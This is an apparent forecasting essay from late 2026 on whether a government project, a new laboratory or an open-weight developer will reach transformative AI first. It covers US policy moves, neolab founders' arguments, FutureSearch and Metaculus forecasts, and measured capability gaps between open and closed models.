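The high rates of government leadership in megaprojects and ambitious science are weaker evidence than they seem. Governments lead very expensive projects largely because nobody else can pay for them, and very difficult ones because private investors doubt they will see a return. Neither reason applies well to frontier AI in 2026. A tenth of a percent of US GDP is only around $30 billion, and Anthropic alone has raised several times that. Transformative AI therefore probably costs enough to count as a megaproject, but private investors can fund it, which was not true of most megaprojects that governments led. The 23% rate for past AI developments deserves more weight, although it comes from years when AI mattered much less to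 national security.

The record covers only innovations made in the United States, so Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out electricity, the railway, the automobile and other technologies that developed across several countries. That makes sense for a question about the US government, but it excludes some of the most important general-purpose technologies.

Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, and those who named a class mentioned megaprojects most often. But the changes were small. Initial forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9), and the average interval was about 50 percentage points wide both before and after. The two most sceptical participants became less certain, and one of them widened their interval from 2–16% to 0–35%.

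The discussion tested the participants' reasons but did not bring them to agreement, so the 34% is mostly an average of what eleven well-informed people already believed. Anderson-Samways and Delaney say that the true uncertainty could be wider than the stated intervals, because there is very little evidence on how accurate such methods are over a decade. Other ways of combining the answers gave similar results, but no statistical method can correct for a mistaken view that the participants share.

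### Whether a government would have enough time

Participants most often gave two reasons against expecting a government-led project. Four thought the US government would rather support the private sector than replace it, because it favors markets and lacks in-house expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a project running.

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates the second reason. Suppose a government-led project has a 5% chance of being first if AIR-10 arrives before officials have had time to organize, and a 45% chance if it arrives later. If the early case has a probability of 30%, the overall chance is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 45% = 33%, close to the workshop's answer. If the probability of the early case rises to 60%, the overall chance falls to 21%, even though the 5% and 45% estimates haven't changed. News about AI progress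 can therefore lower the forecast even when the government has done nothing new.

Some forms of government-led project could be set up quickly. A government laboratory would need years to hire people and install machines, but a contract with a company or a legal order might take weeks, because the company would already have the people and machines. Faster progress could also shock officials into acting, and the government might then spend more than any company can. A government willing to work through the existing laboratories could therefore start late and still reach transformative AI first.

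A government would first have to notice which training run mattered. A company could cross the AIR-10 threshold without the public seeing anything dramatic, and one participant expected the laboratories to "easily break it without any government attention". Officials may care much more about a later threshold, such as an AI that can design weapons or one that is far smarter than people. So a government could lead the project that builds the first superintelligence after a private company has built the first AIR-10 system. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest forecasting that case separately.

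Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an existing system than to develop one. It could buy a license, take a copy under a legal order or nationalize the company. Under the strict rule, all of these count as private development. The chance that the government controls the most powerful system a year after it appears could therefore be a good deal higher than the 34%.

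Participants who expected a government-led project mostly based their forecast on rivalry with China. Three of them thought a project would become more likely if China seemed to be matching or passing the United States, and five said an adversary's breakthrough would make legal compulsion more likely. One pointed to the government's long record in high-risk technology, though another replied that such projects have been rarer since the Cold War. The 2028 and 2032 elections make this harder to predict, since a new president could reverse the policy in either direction.

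### What the US government did in 2026

American officials became much more involved with frontier models in 2026, but almost entirely by testing and using models that companies had built. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced expanded testing agreements with developers. According to NIST (2026), companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

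On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licenses or permits. Developers can decline to share their models early but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments (Breaking Defense, 2026).

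The order fails both parts of the strict test, because it gives officials no say over when training starts or stops, and temporary access to a model for testing is not acquisition. It also counts its 30 days back from release, which is the wrong moment because a laboratory would probably use an AIR-10 system on its own research before releasing it to anyone. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for about a month before the US government knew of it. If AI research is moving several times faster than it used to, a month is enough for several months' progress at the old pace.

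The NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking by June, possibly with help from Anthropic employees working at the agency. The three participants described this pattern, in which a company builds the model and the government acquires it afterwards.

Some people see the order as a first step. The policy writer Dean Ball, who thought it a mistake, argued that it prepares the way for a licensing system. The order was closely contested. Trump had withdrawn it at the last minute a week earlier, and the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it despite David Sacks's efforts to stop it. But even if releasing a model required a license, its training would remain in private hands.

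Outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works. Fortune (2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework, which officials had reviewed that day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. It cited a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

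In June, Transformer described reports that senior officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested giving the government shares. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to tax the companies 50% of their stock and put it in a public fund. Shares alone would not make a project government-led. The workshop's definition of a government laboratory requires that the government hold a majority stake or that officials make up a majority of the management or board, and the project would still have to pass both parts of the strict test.

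In late September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* (2026), the companies agreed to work with outside auditors on safety and to meet regularly to set standards, and the signatories acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

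On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force's announced job is to coordinate federal policy and talk to companies, consumers and religious groups. Although its name sounds like Aschenbrenner's project and an intelligence chief leads it, Trump did not give it a laboratory or any authority over a training run.

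These steps could shorten the delay if the government later decides to act. Officials now have classified tests, regular contact with the companies and a group that reports directly to the president. But they have also spent the year choosing voluntary cooperation, while the laboratories' research has sped up. As of December 2026, the workshop's 34% looks somewhat high. The participants made their forecasts in 2025, when a project had up to a decade to begin, and almost a year of that time has passed without one. The figure shouldn't fall to a few percent, though, because AIR-10 may still take until the 2030s, and one serious attack or theft could change policy within weeks.

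### A Chinese state project

The workshop's 34% chance of a government-led project assumes that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States, which excludes China, the other obvious candidate for state leadership. If the first AIR-10 system has an 85% chance of being American and a 15% chance of being Chinese, ignoring all other countries, the American cases contribute 29 percentage points to the overall chance of a government-led project. The Chinese cases add 3 points if the state would lead a fifth of them, for a total of 32%, or 12 points if it would lead four fifths, for a total of 41%. If China has a much larger chance of being first, the estimate depends more on how its government works with its laboratories.

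The Chinese developers that place highest in public rankings, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent, are companies. The strict rule applies to them as it does to American companies, but outsiders may find it very hard to tell who really controls a Chinese company's training runs. A secret state project would not appear in the rankings.

Transformer's June report mentions two relevant developments in China, though neither amounts to a state project. China extended its legal protection of trade secrets to data and algorithms, which helps its companies protect what they know. At least seven Chinese universities with military ties were also reportedly trying to get Nvidia's H200 chips through brokers and by renting computers, which suggests that these universities, at least, did not have a generous state supply of computing power.

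China also affects the forecast for an American project. Moonshot's best public model was only about three months behind the closed models in early December, so if near-parity were enough to prompt an American project, some of that pressure should already exist. A visible Chinese state project might have a stronger effect than a fast-moving company. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also warn that confident predictions of an American project could lead other countries to start their own, which would give Washington a reason to go ahead.

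## The case for a newcomer

A newcomer could get past today's leaders in two ways. If present methods stall, a laboratory with a different approach could find what those methods lack. Or senior researchers could leave the leading laboratories, take their know-how with them and catch up using the same methods. The debate is more about laboratories that well-known researchers have founded since 2024, often called "neolabs", than about large companies such as Meta and Amazon.

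### Three founders who expect a stall

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He explained his reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He starts from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests, yet may fix one bug by introducing another, then fix that one by bringing back the original. He compares today's models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A classmate who does really well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student because they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

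Evolution may have given people a head start, which would explain the difference. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and their distant ancestors did neither. He infers that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could have too. He says he has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them in public.

He concludes that the present approach will "go some distance and then peter out". For several years, companies could predictably improve their models by adding data and computing power. But the supply of data is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He expects a return to an "age of research", in which ideas are the scarce resource. Asked when someone would build a system that learns as well as a person, he said in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

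Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the expectation that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says of this, "It's complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In October he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He takes this as evidence that language is easy for machines and the physical world is hard.

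AMI is building *world models*, which predict how a situation will change after an action. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) explains why the company doesn't just train a language-style model on video. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so a model that tries to predict all of it does badly. In a video of a windy street, for example, a car's path is fairly predictable, but the movement of each leaf is not. AMI's models are supposed to learn a simplified description that keeps the car and drops the leaves, and to predict within that description. A robot could then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best one. This is still far from working reliably. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that, according to preprints from LeCun's own circle, current models of this kind are brittle.

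David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, objects to training AI on human data. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he calls this data "a kind of fossil fuel that has provided an amazing shortcut". He compares a system that learns from its own experience to a renewable fuel, because it could keep learning without limit. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no human data. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Their page is a good source for what the company plans to do, but because they are investors, it is weak evidence that the plan will work.

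Silver can point to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. But a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of rounds and score each one, while running a company or choosing a research project has neither. In a 2025 paper that The Decoder summarizes, Silver and the researcher Richard Sutton proposed that agents learn in simulations and keep adapting over months or years. Someone would still have to build simulations good enough to learn from. Sutskever, who also expects present methods to reach a limit, told Patel that self-play as used in the past was "too narrow", because it mainly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy.

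### Whether transformative AI needs a new idea

The three founders agree that present methods are missing something but disagree about what it is. A forecaster can therefore take their doubts seriously without giving any one of their alternatives a high chance.

Progress so far shows little sign of stalling. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed since October 2025. Sutskever did say that present methods would keep improving for a while, so one year of fast progress doesn't refute him, but it is still some evidence against a stall.

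Reasoning models also complicate the argument for both sides, because they suggest that new ideas may be necessary and still not help newcomers. They involved a new idea, after adding more text and computing power to the old training method had produced slower gains. But the idea came from OpenAI, which was already a leader, and its main competitors adopted it within months.

How much the missing ability matters depends on the threshold. LeCun says that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable. AI research needs those skills most, so a language model might pass the AIR-10 test by speeding up research on algorithms tenfold, even if it were useless in a factory. It could then help its owner design the world models that LeCun wants. His argument is stronger under the broad definition of transformative AI, because changing the economy as much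 as the industrial revolution did probably requires machines that can do physical work.

Sutskever's argument is harder to dismiss this way. If models can't generalize, they may do badly at the parts of research that a computer can't check, as they did when METR asked them to design tests. The disagreement is therefore about whether the laboratories can turn most of AI research into tasks whose answers a computer can check. If they can, they may not need to solve generalization first.

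If transformative AI requires a new idea, Sutskever argues that a small laboratory has a fair chance of finding it, because past breakthroughs needed little hardware. The 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet ran on two graphics chips. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64, which he estimates are equivalent to about two current chips. He also says the leading companies are less far ahead than their spending suggests, because much of their hardware serves customers, many of their staff build products, and the remaining resources are split among many projects.

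Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it at increasing scales. He argued that a lab with 50 promising ideas needs enough computing power to find out which ones keep working at larger scales. He also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by then. Sutskever answered that SSI has enough computing power to convince itself and others that an idea is right, but he accepted that building the best possible system takes more.

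A newcomer could find the idea and still not be first to transformative AI. Sutskever expects that once a new kind of system is public, competitors will learn that something different is possible and start working out how to build it. They would have far more chips. A newcomer would therefore do better to keep the idea secret until it had reached transformative AI. SSI, which sells nothing, could do this more easily than a company that depends on customers. But it would have to pay for the final system without revenue, and its investors would have to trust results that few people could see.

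### Leaving with the know-how

To compete using present methods, researchers need money, chips and colleagues who know which techniques work, but they don't need a new discovery. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek were all newcomers that reached the frontier quickly. The table dates each one's arrival by its first model that was clearly among the best few in the world.

| Laboratory | Founded | First frontier model | Time taken | Money behind it by then |
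|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | GPT-3, mid-2020 | About 4½ years | A little over $1 billion, mostly from Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 2 years | About $1 billion |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | Just under 2 years | About $12 billion |
| DeepSeek | Mid-2023 | R1, January 2025 | About 1½ years | Undisclosed; its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid |

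The dates involve some judgment. Using GPT-2, from early 2019, as OpenAI's milestone would cut its time to just over three years. Using Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024, as Anthropic's would raise its time to three years and its funding to several billion dollars. DeepSeek's cost is the least certain. The company put the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million in rented computing time, but that excludes salaries, failed experiments and the thousands of chips High-Flyer already owned.

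Anthropic is the clearest case of employees taking know-how to a new company. Its founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they needed less than half the time OpenAI had taken. xAI had Elon Musk's money and built one of the world's largest computing clusters within months. These cases make it hard to argue that outsiders can never catch up. But they are all successes, and a fair test would also include laboratories that failed. Inflection AI had well-known founders from DeepMind and raised about $1.5 billion, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

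Reaching the frontier also costs much more than it used to. Anthropic now spends about $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. At that rate, the billion dollars or so that took it to its first Claude would last less than three weeks, and the $12 billion behind Grok 3 would last about six and a half months. Sutskever, the founder of the best-funded new laboratory, points out that not all of that spending goes into research, but he also told Patel that compute becomes "one of the big differentiators" when everyone uses the same methods. That is the main reason to doubt that copying the leaders will work.

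A newcomer that catches up with the leaders must also keep up with them long enough to be first. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept up, but xAI is no longer among the leaders. In June, Yann LeCun, who runs a competitor, called xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*. A start-up that hires staff away from Google can lose them the same way. SSI lost its chief executive, a co-founder, to Meta after Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy the company.

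The newest test of this route is Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 with three others from Google, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion, partly from Google's parent company, Alphabet. He wrote that it was already running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that AI agents had completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of work to improve the company's models and systems, and that Dean considers his staff at least ten times as productive per person as people elsewhere.

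If that is right, 43 people do the work of about 430. That would be a remarkable start, though the leaders can mount a much larger research effort with their own agents. Dean did not say which metrics he used. The claim matters more as a sign that a small team can now automate much of its own research. Such automation could reduce the value of having thousands of employees and make the chips that agents run on more important.

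### Forecasts for six laboratories

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, published in August 2026 and updated since, forecasts when each of six new laboratories will have a frontier model. FutureSearch sells forecasts and helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*. It expects superhuman AI around 2031, which makes newcomers look late. A reader who expects slower progress therefore has less reason to accept the paper's conclusion, even if they accept its forecasts for the laboratories.

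A laboratory that releases models passes the test when one ranks in the top five on a recognized index. For a laboratory that doesn't release models, such as SSI, reporting and independent experts have to establish that its model is in the same class. The ranges below appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch gives each laboratory about a one-in-ten chance of passing the test before the earlier date.

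| Laboratory and founder | Frontier model: median (range) | Computing power, end of 2028 | Capital raised, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | 0.29 GW (0.06–1.09) | $12.5 billion ($8–34 billion) |
| Reflection AI (Laskin) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | 0.12 GW (0.01–0.6) | $7.6 billion ($3–18 billion) |
| Thinking Machines (Murati) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | 0.9 GW (0.15–1.8) | $8.8 billion ($2–25 billion) |
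| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | 0.16 GW (0.025–0.75) | $4.5 billion ($1.1–15 billion) |
| Discovery Loop (Dean) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | 0.21 GW (0.01–1.15) | $6.5 billion ($0.8–30 billion) |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | 0.028 GW (0.003–0.21) | $2.6 billion ($1–9 billion) |

Computing power here means the electricity the machines draw, in gigawatts. The highest median, for Thinking Machines, is about one gigawatt, compared with the ten that OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centers. The six medians for capital add up to about $43 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic alone had raised by June 2026. Some of the figures are already out of date. Discovery Loop closed its funding round after FutureSearch made its forecast, and the $1.2 billion the company has now raised is above the bottom of FutureSearch's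 range for 2028.

SSI comes out earliest because of its money and chips. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the investment in July 2026. That brought SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within twelve months. But SSI has only about 50 staff, and FutureSearch expects it to employ three former senior staff from the big three laboratories by August 2027, compared with 14 at Reflection.

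Reflection and Thinking Machines have released models that outsiders can judge. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, when the fifth-best model scored 54. Reflection rents its computers from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has a firmer supply of computers through a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of systems from early 2027. Its Inkling model ranked thirteenth when it came out. FutureSearch thinks the company could become a great business without ever reaching the frontier.

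These medians are much later than past entries would suggest. OpenAI, the slowest of the four past entrants, took about four and a half years. The medians put SSI's entry nearly seven years after its founding, Discovery Loop's more than eleven and AMI's more than thirteen. That may be right, given how much costs have risen. But the dates are also later because the definition gives the top five places to individual models, so the third-best laboratory in the world might not count. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places, so even Google would have failed the test that month.

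The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is also higher than the chance in any single row. Each has at least about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by the end of September 2030. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded by then would be at least 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. They aren't independent, because faster progress at the leading laboratories would hurt all six. Even so, SSI alone should have a fairly good chance by that date if its median is only seven months later.

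Having a frontier model is still far from reaching transformative AI first. If there is a 50% chance that one of these laboratories reaches the top five in time, and a 10% chance that a laboratory in that position then reaches transformative AI first, the overall chance is 5%. Both inputs are illustrative, but FutureSearch's own figures seem more consistent with a small chance than with none.

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks about speed more directly, because it counts only laboratories that become leaders within two years of their founding. In June 2026, 41 Metaculus forecasters gave 49.8% to none or one, 32.9% to two or three and 11.9% to four or five, so they thought two or more about as likely as not. This is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's forecasts. SSI and Reflection are already more than two years old, and FutureSearch's range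 for each of the other four starts after that company's two-year limit. The Metaculus forecasters may have defined "leading" more loosely, or expected Chinese companies or companies not yet founded to succeed. The question is weak evidence that even one newcomer will become a leader within two years, because it had only 41 forecasters and its first answer combines none with one.

### Whether the bets need progress to slow

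FutureSearch argues that anyone who invests in these laboratories is betting that language models will plateau. If OpenAI or Anthropic automates its research within a few years, a company that expects its first frontier model in the 2030s will arrive too late. The table supports this. If the first AIR-10 system appears at the end of 2028, the case for these six depends on early arrivals by SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines, and FutureSearch gives each only somewhat more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. If it appears in 2040, all six median arrival dates will have passed. A newcomer's chances therefore depend heavily on when the first AIR-10 system appears, and recent news of faster progress makes them look worse.

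The billions that newcomers have raised are poor evidence of their chances of being first, because investors can profit even if a newcomer isn't first. A laboratory can sell a useful product or sell itself to a larger company. The UK government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund, which has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, presumably also cares about having a strong AI company in London.

A slowdown wouldn't remove the leaders' advantages either. Sutskever himself thinks that companies whose methods had stalled could still earn "stupendous revenue". They could use it to try many approaches, hire the people who had the missing idea, or buy those people's company. Google is already connected to one possible competitor through Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop. A long stall would make a newcomer's victory much more likely than it is now, but perhaps still less likely than a recovery by one of the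 incumbents.

LeCun's supporters can reply that these forecasts rely on the wrong measures. The main indices test language, programming and reasoning, so a system that understood the physical world could be a great advance and still score nothing. FutureSearch agrees that if AMI is right, "its success will barely show up on these metrics". FutureSearch's June 2039 median is therefore partly a forecast of when AMI will build something that a text-based index can rank.

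This is a good reason not to read the AMI date as the date of a breakthrough, and it applies to Ineffable too. It is a weaker reason to expect either company to be first. AIR-10 has no text-based entry requirement, so a world model could pass without being able to chat. But it would have to help with programming, mathematics and the design of experiments, where language models are strongest. A newcomer with a different kind of system has a better chance on a threshold that includes physical work, such as running a factory or driving anywhere. The first signs of its success would probably come from robots.

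## The case for a developer of open-weight models

A developer of open-weight models could reach transformative AI first without inventing a new kind of system. Moonshot, whose Kimi models lead the open-weight rankings, uses methods similar to those of the leading American laboratories. It has stayed within months of them with far less computing power, so one good idea might put it ahead. As of 2026, an open developer that came first would most likely be Chinese.

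### Openness and country

Chinese developers have been closely associated with open weights for only a short time. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, points out that the open models people talked about used to be almost always Meta's, but in the year to February 2026 they all came from China. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, trace Chinese developers' turn to open weights to two shocks in late 2022. In October the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and a month later the release of ChatGPT showed Chinese developers how far behind they were. Open-weight models became central to their work as they hurried to catch up.

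There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max but has not published its weights, while OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models that are weaker than their best closed ones. Companies also change their policies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Meta, by contrast, was reportedly preparing a closed model less than two years after Mark Zuckerberg published his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

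A forecaster who gives China a 15% chance of being first shouldn't assume that open developers also have a 15% chance. In some of the cases where a Chinese developer is first, its model would be closed, and an American company such as Amazon could be first with an open model.

### Three different claims

"Open source will win" can mean that a company that publishes its weights reaches transformative AI first, that a loose community of developers builds it together, or that an open copy appears soon after a closed laboratory gets there. Only the first two meanings concern who will be first, and much of the evidence people offer for them supports only the third.

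A volunteer community is the least likely kind of open-weight developer to reach transformative AI first. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a large training run, so companies put them in the same building with very fast connections. Volunteers with scattered machines and ordinary internet links can't easily do that. They also lack the training data that companies use. For example, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and code but not its training data, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch.

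A community could more plausibly improve a model that a company has already trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage that teaches a base model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Anyone with enough chips could have tried this once K3's weights were public, but Moonshot did it, using its own training software and test environments for hundreds of kinds of work. If an outsider ever takes an open model past the frontier, it will probably be another well-funded company.

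### The measured gaps

Several organizations have measured how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI uses its general capability index and an index of hacking ability, and reports results from the latter in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the US government's testing center, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the best American models.

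| Date | Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, two leading open models | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

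The gap between Chinese models and the US frontier is similar. It has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, from around the start of 2026.

Part of the variation comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. For its May figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled them many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grows from four months to six.

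The six-month figure also fits better with Epoch AI's other results. The open models were 8 points behind on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress.

The choice of tests matters even more. A developer can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score without making the model equally good at real work. Private tests are harder to prepare for. Around the middle of 2026, a comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Both gaps were smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

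The private figure could be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. But the private tests are probably still closer to the truth, because a threshold such as AIR-10 depends on research problems that nobody has published in advance.

Hacking is a useful case because governments test it closely. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence.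 This gap of four to seven months was down from 6–10 months in 2025. The security firm Lyptus Research found a similar gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

### What the gaps leave out

As Raschka warned about the public rankings, unreleased closed models make the true gap larger than these figures suggest. For example, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, although it may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and released Fable 5, which has about the same estimated score, in June. Dating that level of ability from the public release therefore places it about three and a half months too late.

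Chinese companies also use their models privately before releasing them, so only the extra time that American laboratories wait should be added to the gap. That extra time may be growing, because the American laboratories do more safety testing and now hold back models that are good at hacking.

Every figure in the table also measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A forecaster usually wants to know how long the followers will take to reach where the leaders are today. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index and estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Moonshot's own trend gave December 2026, a gap of eight to nine months. Both gaps are well above the best Chinese model's lag at the time, which was four to five months.

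### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Two of Moonshot's 2026 models are the best evidence that an open developer could lead. The company announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3.1 Pro followed on October 23, and TechNode confirmed on November 5 that the model's weights were also public (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

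The table compares the best open or soon-to-be-open model with closed models on Artificial Analysis's index at four points in 2026. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the July scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the October scores from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Artificial Analysis published the score for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

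| Date | Best open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | GPT-5.5: 60; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7: 57 |
| July 17 | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: higher; Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5: about level |
| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: 53 |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

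Scores are comparable only within a row, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 52 in April and 44 in July. In late October, a model from a company that was about to publish its weights outscored the best models from OpenAI and Google and trailed only one Anthropic model.

Kimi lost that position when the tests changed in October, and it then trailed Fable 5.2 by 19 points. K3.1 Pro may have been near the frontier mainly on the kinds of work that the old tests covered.

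K3 had shown the same pattern in July. On Artificial Analysis's index it scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 then estimated K3's score on Epoch AI's index from the first available results and got a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The two gaps differ mainly because Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 does well. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each test is. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

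Hacking tests showed a larger difference. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained full control in about 20 cases, and K3 in none.

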